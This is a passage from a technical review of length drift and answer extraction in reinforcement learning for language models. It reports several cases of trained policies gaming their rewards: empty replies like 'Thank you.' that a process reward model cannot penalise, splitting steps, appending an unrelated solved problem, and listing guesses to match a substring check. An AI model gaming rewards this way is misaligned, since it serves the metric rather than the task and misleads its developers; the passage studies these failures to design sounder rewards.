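These runs were stable, but none approached the 29.2% peak. After 300 steps, one of them averaged 41.1% across four tests, compared with 41.8% for PPO on a verifiable reward and 40.0% for the starting policy. The policy also kept producing answers that the critic overrated. At the start, the share of answers that earned a reward was at most 1 percentage point above the share that were correct, but by step 300 the gap was about 5 points. All these results come from one small model trained on mathematics, so they don't show whether a threshold would work as well for open-ended questions, where correctness is harder to define.

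### Reward models that score wordy answers too low

The critic's bias came from a real link between length and error. A reward model can develop a similar bias when its developers overcorrect for a preference for long answers.

The GSM8K experiment by Fein and colleagues shows how large this reversal can be. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the correct solution scored above the incorrect one:

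| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was wordy. AllenAI-Llama-8B was only slightly better than chance.

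Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the curation of the newer models' training data. This is plausible, but they compared finished models, not versions of the same model with and without the curation. The test may also be flawed, because a language model wrote the wordy solutions by expanding the concise ones and may have introduced mistakes or clumsy passages that deserved a lower score.

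One result suggests that much of the loss in accuracy on wordy solutions comes from something those solutions have in common, rather than from isolated mistakes. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal state that separated wordy correct solutions from concise ones, and removed it before the model calculated its score. Accuracy on wordy solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B, with almost no change on concise ones. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was only about two points, too small to rule out chance.

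Fein and colleagues did not train a policy against these reward models, so their results don't show that doing so would make its answers shorter. Other measurements suggest the opposite. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, all four newer models still gave higher scores to longer answers on average, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy against Skywork-Llama-8B without a length penalty, its answers got slightly longer.

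These findings are compatible. The wordy solutions were nearly three times as long as the concise ones, and far longer than most answers a policy would write. A reward model could give such padded solutions low scores and still score longer answers higher within the usual range. If so, the reversed bias would limit how long answers become without making them shorter than they were at the start of training.

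Lamparth and colleagues give a more general reason not to predict a policy's behavior from a test of this kind. They define overcorrection as a correction that, through training, lowers the true quality of the policy's answers without shifting its behavior toward another bias. They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish this from a successful correction, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer, because training moves the policy to answers outside that set. By this definition, the GSM8K results are a warning sign of overcorrection but don't establish it.

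### Rewards that score an answer step by step

With a process reward model, the pressure on length depends partly on how the step scores are combined. A rule for combining them can favor short answers even if each step's score is unrelated to length.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labeled individual steps of mathematical solutions as correct or incorrect. They used the reward model to train three Qwen models, with a blank line marking the end of each step.

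They first summed the scores of the current and later solution steps, as in *DeepSeekMath*, and training collapsed by about training step 25. Solution steps that described a plan scored higher than those that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without calculating. In one example, when asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, the policy wrote seven steps under headings, each explaining which identity to use, and never gave a number.

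Cheng and colleagues then replaced the sum with the lowest step score, because one bad step can ruin a solution. Training was now stable for over 200 training steps, but around step 270 the reward rose sharply while true accuracy collapsed. The policy had begun to reply to mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. This eventually happened in every run that relied only on the process reward model.

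The replies scored well because the process reward model scores each step using only the question and the text so far. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and a solution could still follow it, so the model cannot penalize the policy for stopping there.

Taking the lowest score probably strengthened the incentive. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a short, harmless phrase is the safest answer. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a bad score, a one-step answer would avoid bad scores 95% of the time, but a 20-step answer only 36% of the time.

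Cheng and colleagues remedied this by choosing about 800 of their 8,000 problems at random and giving an extra point on those for matching the known answer. An empty reply such as "Thank you." never matches. Because the policy could not reliably distinguish the randomly chosen problems from the rest, habitually sending empty replies would lower its average reward. Training was then about as stable as with verifiable rewards alone.

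The mixed reward also gave the best average accuracy for all three models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average was 53.3%, compared with 49.3% for the process reward alone. Most of that difference came from AMC 2023, a test with only 40 problems, where the scores were 82.5% and 60.0%. On the other four tests, the averages were about 46% and 45%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect the later collapse into empty replies. The stability of training is therefore stronger evidence for adding known answers than the benchmark scores are.

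Even with known answers to check against, one run collapsed toward longer answers when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward in the mixed set-up. A few long, highly repetitive answers happened to contain a result that matched the answer key, so they earned full credit. Within five updates the policy had learned to repeat itself, and accuracy fell sharply.

### More steps or fewer from the same process reward model

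*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a process reward model that explains and marks each step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The policy started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models that Cheng and colleagues had trained, but several of the *ScalePRM* rewards led to padded replies instead of empty ones.

One of these rewards combined the share of correct steps with the verdict:

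$$r=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps marked correct, $n$ is the total number of steps, and $y$ is 1 if the verdict is favorable and 0 if not. Suppose a ten-step solution contains one mistake, so that $k/n=0.9$. If the policy splits the correct parts until there are 30 steps, $k/n$ rises to about 0.97 even though the mistake remains. The policy did learn to do this. A problem it solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later, with simple additions spread over several steps.

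Another reward had the opposite effect because it divided the credit for each step by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as a single correct step earned 1. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step.

The process reward model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the reward combined its marks. Fewer steps don't necessarily mean fewer words. Cheng and colleagues also saw a collapse to one step after they subtracted a baseline that penalized answers with more steps, but their policy had stopped using blank lines and wrote one very long step. Because of this format drift, a count of steps would wrongly suggest that the answer had become shorter.

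Padding in *ScalePRM* was most extreme when the reward was the verdict alone and there were no format rules. The policy attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem it could already solve. The process reward model based its verdict on the added problem and gave full marks. With the step-marking models, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on competition problems fell almost to zero.

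Rahman and colleagues prevented this by giving no reward unless a solution had exactly one final answer, one answer box and no text after the answer. With these rules, the best policy trained on the verdict averaged 47.4% across six tests, compared with 43.9% for training on a verifiable reward. Because the verdict is a single mark for the whole solution, splitting or merging steps no longer changes the reward directly.

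### What predicts the direction

The best starting point is the length-shift formula, which predicts that answers will get shorter if length and reward have a negative covariance among the policy's own answers to the same prompt. Reward here means the final number used in training, after any correction, threshold or rule for combining steps. In the frozen-critic sweep, each stronger correction raised the reward of long answers relative to short ones, and the changes in length followed exactly the same order as the strength of the corrections.

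Measurements on answers the policy did not write can be misleading, as the GSM8K test was for Skywork-Llama-8B. Measurements on the policy's own answers can also go out of date, so developers need to repeat them as the policy changes. A policy that has just begun training on mathematics is very unlikely to reply "Thank you.", so measurements on its first answers would not reveal the collapse that Cheng and colleagues saw around step 270.

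The effect of the same kind of reward on answer length can also depend on the model and the training algorithm. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) added a process reward model to several reinforcement learning algorithms and compared answer lengths with and without it. Under GRPO, it made answers 8% shorter for a model with 4 billion parameters but 22% longer for one with 1.7 billion. Under another algorithm, GPG, it made answers shorter for both models, by 17% for the larger and 3% for the smaller.

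## How much of the change in length comes from the training algorithm?

The same reward can lengthen a model's answers under one training algorithm and shorten them under another, so the direction of drift depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. Because the algorithm can change length even when the reward does not depend on it, drift alone does not prove that a reward is biased.

### How GRPO weakens the penalty on long wrong answers

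DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, wrote longer and longer answers during training as its accuracy rose. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that part of this growth may come from a division in the formula of GRPO, the algorithm used to train the model. Many researchers had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

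Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO moves the policy's weights in this direction:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the change in the weights that makes a token more probable. All tokens in an answer share the advantage $A_i$, but the formula divides it by that answer's own length. Suppose two wrong answers to the same question both have an advantage of −1:

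| Length of the wrong answer | Push on each token in GRPO | Push on each token with a fixed divisor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |

GRPO lengthens wrong answers because it divides each answer's loss by the answer's length. If a policy makes a fatal mistake within its first 100 tokens, it can stop there or continue to 1,000 tokens and still be wrong, and the reward is 0 either way. With a fixed divisor, training pushes both choices down equally, and the pushes cancel on average because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. With GRPO's divisor, the penalty per token is ten times larger for stopping than for continuing, so the end token becomes less probable and wrong answers grow longer.

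When an answer is correct, its advantage is positive and the effect reverses. Each token of a short correct answer gets a larger boost than each token of a long one, so correct answers tend to get shorter.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a longer answer adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. This is true of the total, which is −1 for each of the two wrong answers in the table. But the choice to stop happens at a single token, and the push on that token still depends on the answer's length. Fatemi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about direction by arguing that a negative advantage makes the end token less probable and a positive one makes it more probable.

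The effect on average length is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. The advantages in a group add up to zero, which supports this, so the division should mainly widen the gap in length between right and wrong answers. The average could still rise, because wrong answers have more room to grow, up to the token limit, than correct answers have to shrink. The same paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

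### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues propose a correction, Dr. GRPO, that divides the sum of each answer's token losses by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that step gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using a verifiable reward. Under both algorithms, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO reduced this later growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. Some of the growth therefore accompanied real improvement, and some came from the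 algorithm. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

The same problem can affect training runs labeled PPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text fills the same number of tokens.

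Other work also links growth in length to training on wrong answers. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. The effect on accuracy may be small, however. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected version of GRPO to repeat its experiments on training with only correct or only incorrect answers, and performance trends stayed the same.

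A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. On the smaller model, they compared a loss that divides by answer length with one that weights all tokens equally. Answer length grew substantially without the division and stayed flat with it. They therefore left the division out at first to encourage long reasoning, then restored it later to stop the growth.

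Their explanation is that long correct answers receive a stronger total signal when it isn't divided by their length. But long wrong answers also receive a stronger total penalty, so this can explain growth only if longer answers to the same question are more often right. That is plausible early in training, when a short answer may contain hardly any reasoning. The experiments also differed in model size, clipping rule and use of a KL penalty, any of which could have affected the result. So the formula shows that dividing by length distorts the update, but it can't be used to predict whether removing the division will make a particular policy's answers longer or shorter.

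### How PPO shares credit between tokens

The way PPO estimates advantages is a further source of drift. Let $R$ be the difference between the actual reward and the critic's last prediction. PPO passes $R$ back through the answer, multiplying it by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. At $\lambda=0.95$, a common setting, the end token gets all of $R$, a token 14 places earlier gets about half, and a token 100 places earlier gets less than 1%.

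If the answer did worse than the critic predicted, training makes the last few tokens less probable, including the end token, but barely changes the probability of the earlier choices to continue. The policy therefore becomes less likely to stop. If the answer did better than predicted, training raises the end token's probability the most, and the policy becomes more likely to stop.

Fatemi and colleagues express this through the average loss per token. For an answer of $T$ tokens, with $\lambda<1$, they show that

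$$\text{average loss}\;\approx\;-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

up to a constant factor. For $R=-1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the formula gives 0.2 at 100 tokens and 0.02 at 1,000, so a longer wrong answer has a lower loss. For $R=+1$ the signs reverse, and the shorter answer has the lower loss. At $\lambda=1$ the main term no longer depends on length. Fatemi and colleagues still advise against that setting, because errors in the critic's predictions then add up over the whole answer and make training slow or unstable.

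The approximation requires the critic's predictions to change very little from one token to the next. In the worst case, at 1,000 tokens, changes of only 0.001 per token could outweigh the main term.

To test the prediction, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, even after many attempts. Every answer earned the same reward, −0.5. The answers still grew longer during training, and the loss fell as they did.

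This is strong evidence that answers can grow without any reward for length, because no answer earned more than another. It is weaker evidence that minimizing the loss drove the growth. Fatemi and colleagues treat the link between length and loss as proof of this, but by their own formula the loss would fall whenever answers grew, whatever the cause. Their loss also averaged over the tokens of each answer, so the division by length that Liu and colleagues criticize may have contributed. A critic that had fully learned to predict −0.5 would have made $R$ zero, but Fatemi and colleagues argue that the critic never fully learns this, because a penalty holds it close to its previous version.

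Fatemi and colleagues also trained the same model on the same four problems with GRPO, and its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. All the rewards in each group were equal, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty remained. They suggest that short answers incur a smaller penalty. This can't be the full explanation, because a policy still at its starting point has no penalty to reduce, so something else must have moved it first. Still, the two algorithms changed answer length in opposite directions on problems where the reward never varied.

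On problems the model sometimes solved, answers became shorter under both algorithms. After PPO training on eight such problems, average length across four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Accuracy rose only on the multiple-choice science test and fell by one to three points on the three mathematics tests.

The algorithm may not have caused all of that shortening. Before this training, the model's correct answers on one of the mathematics tests averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong answers 11,519. Hard problems account for some of this gap, but if wrong answers are also longer within a single problem, a reward for correctness has a negative covariance with length. Even an algorithm with no length bias would then be expected to shorten answers, according to the length-shift formula.

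Before the recent reasoning models, researchers already knew that a technical choice in PPO could change output length. In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported that reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in a training batch to a standard spread, shortened a model's summaries. Developers use whitening to keep training stable, not to control length.

### The token limit

Training code stops an answer when it reaches a maximum number of tokens, and that limit can affect length well before most answers reach it. Tang and colleagues trained their 104-billion-parameter model with limits of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the higher limit, answers were nearly twice as long on average, but the reward was only slightly higher.

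Tang and colleagues also followed simple questions that the policy already answered correctly at the first attempt. Answers to these questions kept growing too, which they call "length inertia" and attribute to the loss that gives every token equal weight. But a question whose sampled answers are all correct gives the policy nothing to learn from, so growth on such questions must have carried over from training on harder ones. The policy uses the same weights for all questions, so a tendency to write more that helps on hard problems can easily spread to easy ones.

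A limit can also make a reward depend on length when its designers did not intend it to. If the program cuts off an answer before it states a result, that answer earns nothing, even if the reasoning was on course to succeed. In the PPO runs by Fatemi and colleagues, the limit was 20,000 tokens and an answer with no answer box earned −1, half a point less than a wrong answer in a box. Very long answers therefore risked a lower reward. Raising the limit removes some of this pressure, so two runs with different limits don't really have the same reward, even if the code that calculates it is identical. (The limits used in evaluation cause a separate problem, because they can cut off answers that the policy would have finished.)

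### Separating the reward from the algorithm

To find out where drift comes from, developers can vary the loss while holding the reward fixed, then vary the reward while holding the loss fixed. The comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO varies only the loss. *Ring-Zero* includes both kinds of comparison, since Tang and colleagues also compared two rules for the part of the reward that checks format.

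The looser rule required only that the reasoning appear between a pair of tags. Answers grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and Tang and colleagues found that the policy was adding endless garbled text after its answer. The growth stopped under the stricter rule, which also required tags around the final answer and the end token directly after them. In this case the problem was the reward, which did not favor length but gave the policy no incentive to stop.

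Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, varied the reward more widely. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about sound recordings, and used GRPO in every run:

| Reward | What happened to length |
|---|---|
| Correct answer and required format | Fell almost to zero |
| The same, plus a score from a model judge for meeting a rubric | Grew out of control |
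| The same, plus the rubric score and a length penalty | Settled at a stable level |

Rubric criteria can favor longer answers, as earlier experiments also suggested. In the third run, meeting one more of the five equally weighted criteria added 0.1 points, and the length penalty subtracted the same amount for about 170 tokens. Extra reasoning therefore raised the total reward only if it used fewer than about 170 tokens for each additional criterion it met.

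Since the algorithm was the same throughout, the reward must account for the differences between these runs, though the reward's effect may have depended on the algorithm. Yu and colleagues did not vary the loss, so the collapse in the first run has at least two possible causes. Short answers may have been just as accurate on these questions, or GRPO's division may have given short correct answers too much weight. Accuracy on one of their tests rose from 65.2% to 75.2% in that run despite the lost reasoning.

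This result also limits what we can conclude from the experiments on mathematics. Plain GRPO with a reward for correct answers lengthened answers in the study by Liu and colleagues but nearly eliminated the reasoning in this one. An algorithm's effect on length depends on the task and the starting model, so developers need to measure it in their own setting.

A full test needs at least four runs, one for each combination of two rewards and two losses. Changing only the reward or only the loss can miss an interaction between them. For example, GRPO's division of the loss by response length lengthens wrong answers and shortens correct ones, so its effect may change when a different reward changes which answers count as good. All four runs should share the same starting model, prompts, token limit and KL penalty, and their updates should match in size. Fatemi and colleagues estimate that deleting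 the division by length makes GRPO's loss roughly 1,000 to 30,000 times larger, and a policy that takes bigger steps may drift further for that reason alone.

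## How do answer-extraction programs misread answers whose form has changed?

Developers often measure how drift affects a model's ability with an answer extractor, a program that searches the model's output for patterns its programmers expected. If training changes how the model states its results, the extractor can start missing correct answers, or start finding ones it used to miss.

### From text to verdict

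Suppose the model's answer to the earlier question, "What is 15% of 80?", ends with `\boxed{12.0}`, and the key is 12. The extractor first looks for a candidate, here the contents of the last answer box. It then normalises the candidate, or rewrites it in a standard form, for instance by removing spaces and trailing zeros, and compares the result with the key. If it finds no candidate, it normally marks the answer wrong.

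Many extractors try several rules in a fixed order to find a candidate answer. The extractor in *SEPAL* (2026), a method for combining the answers of several language models, removes the reasoning section and then looks for an explicit final-answer marker near the end of the text. If it finds none and the question is multiple-choice, it tries weaker patterns. It takes the last match of the highest-ranked kind and returns "invalid" if nothing matches.

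Each common rule fails on a different kind of correct answer:

| Where the program looks | Correct answer that defeats it | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer box | "Answer: 12" | Nothing |
| Line beginning "Answer:" | `\boxed{12}` | Nothing |
| Words after "the answer is" | "12" | Nothing |
| Last number in the text | "The result is 12. As a check, 10% is 8 and 5% is 4." | 4 |
| Any of these | A long solution that hits the token limit before its result | Nothing, or a number from the working |

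Shorter answers tend to cause the first three failures because the model drops the box or the cue, while longer answers are more prone to the last two.

*ABCD* (2026) counted how often each rule succeeded on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The first rule, which looks for the words "answer is", worked on over 95% of outputs for most models but only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models. The main cause was formatting, such as missing spaces. The program therefore used its less dependable rules far more often for those two models.

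### Correct answers that the program doesn't find

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public leaderboard whose hardest mathematics test required answers to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The prompt showed five worked examples. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user, ChuckMcSneed, noted that this model scored far below the base model from which it was trained. The leaderboard's staff replied that its answers lacked the required ending, so even correct ones did not count. The more capable model may have done worse because a base model tends to continue the pattern in its prompt, whereas later training gives a model its own way of ending answers.

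Hugging Face later re-scored all 3,751 models on the leaderboard with Math-Verify, a more flexible program. Scores on this test rose by an average of 4.66 points, according to its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because the old program could not read their answer boxes.

The same problem can distort a comparison of one model before and after training. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters that learned to imitate its own answers to a prompt asking for brevity. Its average answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, shrank from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. Three scoring programs gave very different accounts of what happened to its accuracy:

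| Scoring program | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "Answer:" lines, compares text | 18.55% | 84.97% |
| Also reads answer boxes, compares text | 78.15% | 85.70% |
| Math-Verify, compares mathematical value | 96.35% | 93.00% |

The first program shows a gain of 66 points and the third a loss of 3. The prompt had asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the original model usually put its result in a box. Most of the gain under the first program must have come from the model starting to write the "Answer:" line, because adding the ability to read boxes raised the score by 59.6 points before training and only 0.7 afterwards. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* attributes the gain to simpler notation after training, but these figures show that can't be the main cause.

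Most of the apparent loss under Math-Verify also came from a change in answer format. Many of the trained model's answers had an "Answer:" line but no box. With its default settings, Math-Verify extracts an answer from such a line only if it contains a number or simple arithmetic, so it misses a name, an option letter or the word "north". A second pass, which put the contents of the line into a box and tried again, recovered 3.23 points after training and at most 0.73 before it. This reduces the loss from 3.35 points to less than one. For a 14-billion-parameter model trained in the same way, it turns a loss of 3.5 points into a gain of at least 1.2.

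### Correct answers that the program finds but rejects

A program can extract the right answer and still fail to match it to the key. Text comparison treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers, and does the same with $2\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{8}$. Programs such as Math-Verify convert both expressions to symbolic form and check whether they are equal. In the table above, switching from text comparison to Math-Verify added 18.2 points before training but only 7.3 afterwards, partly because the trained model wrote its results in plainer notation. A developer who used text comparison throughout would have counted that change in notation as an improvement in mathematics.

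Number formats that differ between languages can cause similar errors. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several models to reason in Greek, where a full stop separates thousands and a comma marks the decimal. Their scoring program followed English conventions. It read 114.200 as 114.2 and would have read 3,5 as 35, so it could reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. The fault affected only 5 of 1,100 mathematics answers, but it penalised the model for writing numbers as Greek readers expect, and an English test would not have revealed it. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found the same weakness in a public extractor for a multilingual mathematics test.

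### Wrong candidates and unfinished answers

A program that extracts the wrong candidate answer gives no sign of the error. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for a final line of the form "The answer is" followed by a letter, but their first scoring program took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program took an option from the explanation instead. On one set of questions, this produced a false advantage of 29.8 points for the fine-tuned model, whose answers were shorter. The advantage disappeared once the program looked for the requested line first.

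Taking the last number in the text has the same weakness. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) used such a rule for school mathematics problems and acknowledged that it makes errors in both directions, but argued that they tend to cancel out over a large test. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, rejected the rule because they were tracking which problems a model gained or lost during training. The last number in unfinished reasoning is nearly random, so the rule moves problems between solved and unsolved even when the model hasn't changed. They argue that a consistently strict program lowers every score by a similar amount, so most of the error disappears when they subtract one score from another. In one of their pilot runs, the last-number rule had supplied 78% of the answers found.

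Neither kind of cancellation is reliable when the form of answers changes. If training makes a model add remarks after its result, the last-number rule makes more errors, but only in one direction. A strict program's error also grows if the model stops using the form the program requires.

Xu and colleagues found a related problem with the token limit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct solutions written by a much larger model, and it picked up the larger model's wordy style. On a set of 1,163 problems, the share of answers that hit the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round of training. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so the method appeared to cause a greater loss of ability than any other they tested. On AIME problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the same method raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points, even though the limit still cut off 36% to 46% of the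 answers.

### Exact match and substring search

String matching takes two forms: exact match, where the whole normalised text must equal the key, and substring search, where the text need only contain it. Between them is the F1 score, which *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines as

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the answer's words that are in the key and $R$ is the share of the key's words that are in the answer. With the key "Paris", the three methods give these scores:

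| Answer | Exact match | Substring search | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The capital is Paris | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Lyon, Marseille or Paris | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Exact match gives a correct answer written as a full sentence the same score as a wrong answer. If a policy that used to give bare results began to reply in full sentences, its score would fall to zero even if every answer were correct.

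A substring search is too lenient, because each extra guess in a response is another chance to include the key. Suppose a policy's first guess is right 40% of the time, its second 15% and its third 10%. Listing all three raises its score from 40% to 65%, even though its guesses are no more accurate.

Policies learn to exploit this. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains models to use a search engine, reports that an early reward led the policy to write very long answers that were more likely to include the right one. The paper calls this reward exact match, but extra words can only lose points under strict exact match, so the program was probably searching for the key inside the answer. Using F1 as the reward fixed the problem. In *MaskSearch* (2025), the reward was the share of the key's words that appeared in the answer, and the policy padded its answers with irrelevant material. A length penalty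 made answers much shorter, but the policy then listed several candidates in the space it had left. The developers eventually used a model judge as the reward. F1 would not have fully solved their problem, since it gives a plain statement and a list of guesses the same score in the table above.

### Extraction rate and conditional accuracy

If an answer that the program can't find counts as wrong, a benchmark score is the product of two quantities:

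$$\text{measured accuracy}=\text{extraction rate}\times\text{conditional accuracy}$$

Conditional accuracy is the accuracy among only those outputs in which the program found an answer. In the following invented case, a base model and a trained version of it answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers found | 950 | 700 |
| Answers found and correct | 570 | 455 |
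| Extraction rate | 95% | 70% |
| Conditional accuracy | 60% | 65% |
| Measured accuracy | 57% | 45.5% |

If the extraction rate had stayed at 95%, the trained model's conditional accuracy of 65% would have given a score of 61.75%, a gain of 4.75 points. The fall in the extraction rate lowers that score by 16.25 points, so the model appears to have lost 11.5 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a similar pattern on Greek mathematics problems. Their trained Qwen model scored 83.3%, compared with 92.9% for its base model. The trained model left out the requested answer line 18.2% of the time, and the base model 3.3%. The gap in scores almost vanished among answers that had the line, where the trained model scored 95.8% and the base model 96.0%.

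This doesn't prove that the trained model was as good as the base model. When the line was missing, the program searched the rest of the text. The published figures imply that it marked only about a quarter of those answers correct. Either the program misread many of them, or the model tended to omit the line on problems it couldn't solve.

Conditional accuracy can be badly misleading for this reason. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy to agree with the majority of its own answers, and it collapsed into endless repetition. In one run on AIME problems, the share of unfinished answers rose from 4.2% to 76.4%, while measured accuracy rose from 17.6% to 19.2%. No unfinished answer could count as correct, so accuracy among finished answers must have risen from about 18% to 81%. Yet the policy was close to unusable, and the problems it still finished were presumably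 the easier ones. The 300 missing answers in the invented case may also belong to harder questions, so the rise from 60% to 65% may not be an improvement.

The extraction rate is also uninformative when the program nearly always finds something. A rule that takes the last number in a response has an extraction rate close to 100% on mathematics. When it takes the wrong number, the error lowers the conditional accuracy and looks like the model's own mistake.

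### Better prompts and better extraction

Xu and colleagues used one prompt throughout, which asked for the result in an answer box. Their program looked for a box and, if there was none, for the words "the answer is". If it found neither, it recorded no answer. They logged which rule had found each answer, so that they wouldn't mistake a model that had stopped using boxes for one that had become worse at mathematics. They also logged the share of unfinished answers at every stage of training, and where it changed sharply, they did not count newly failed problems as lost ability.

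Saving the full text of every answer lets developers correct mistakes later. During the development of *SEPAL*, a rule for yes-or-no questions turned out to be too narrow. The developers corrected it in the program that all their methods shared and re-scored every saved answer the correction affected.

Another approach is to prompt the model for an answer that needs little extraction. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all twelve of their fine-tuned models did worse than the base model on commonsense questions, a deficit of 3.0 points that looked like forgetting. When they asked the same 300 questions with a prompt that requested only a letter, the deficit became an advantage of 1.7 points.

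They seem right to have withdrawn the claim of forgetting, but the reversal is weaker than it sounds. With 300 questions and an accuracy near 80%, a single score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a lead of 1.7 points is compatible with no difference. The new prompt also removed the long reasoning, so the original deficit may have come from faulty reasoning rather than misread answers. A letter-only prompt is also unsuitable for some tasks. On logic questions, it reduced the base model's accuracy to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

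Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, repaired both the prompt and the extraction. They compared a reasoning model called ProRL with the model from which Nvidia's researchers had trained it, using puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym. ProRL had trained on that collection and usually followed its answer format, but the base model often did not. Wu and colleagues made the instructions clearer and had the program look first for answer tags, then for the last box, and finally for any text after the reasoning section. They also added rules for individual tasks:

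- For prime factors, the program reduced "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" to "3 × 11 × 17" and wrote out powers as repeated multiplication.
- For palindromes, it removed the spaces from answers such as "k h g a g h k".
- For very large or small numbers, it converted different styles of scientific notation to one.

These repairs matter because Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. Without them, a base model that solved a puzzle but wrote the answer in the wrong notation would look unable to solve it. Large differences remained even with the repairs. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, the base model succeeded on 12% of first attempts and ProRL on 96%.

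Repairs can also be too lenient. Removing spaces from a palindrome doesn't change the answer, but for a planning task the program kept the first item whenever the model gave a list instead of a single value. That could credit a model that had not settled on an answer. The developers designed most of the rules around the base model's habits, so the rules could also favor that model slightly.

### When the extractor supplies the reward

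A flawed extractor does more harm in training than in testing, because the policy adapts to it. Suppose a policy writes eight correct answers to one question but puts only four of them in answer boxes. An accurate reward would give all eight the same score, so their advantages in GRPO would be zero. An extractor that reads only boxes gives the boxed answers 1 and the others 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update makes the boxed answers more probable and the others, including their correct reasoning, less probable, even though the box is the only consistent difference between the two groups.

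With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a boxed answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.04$ that factor is $e^{25}$, so practically every correct answer from that policy would be boxed.

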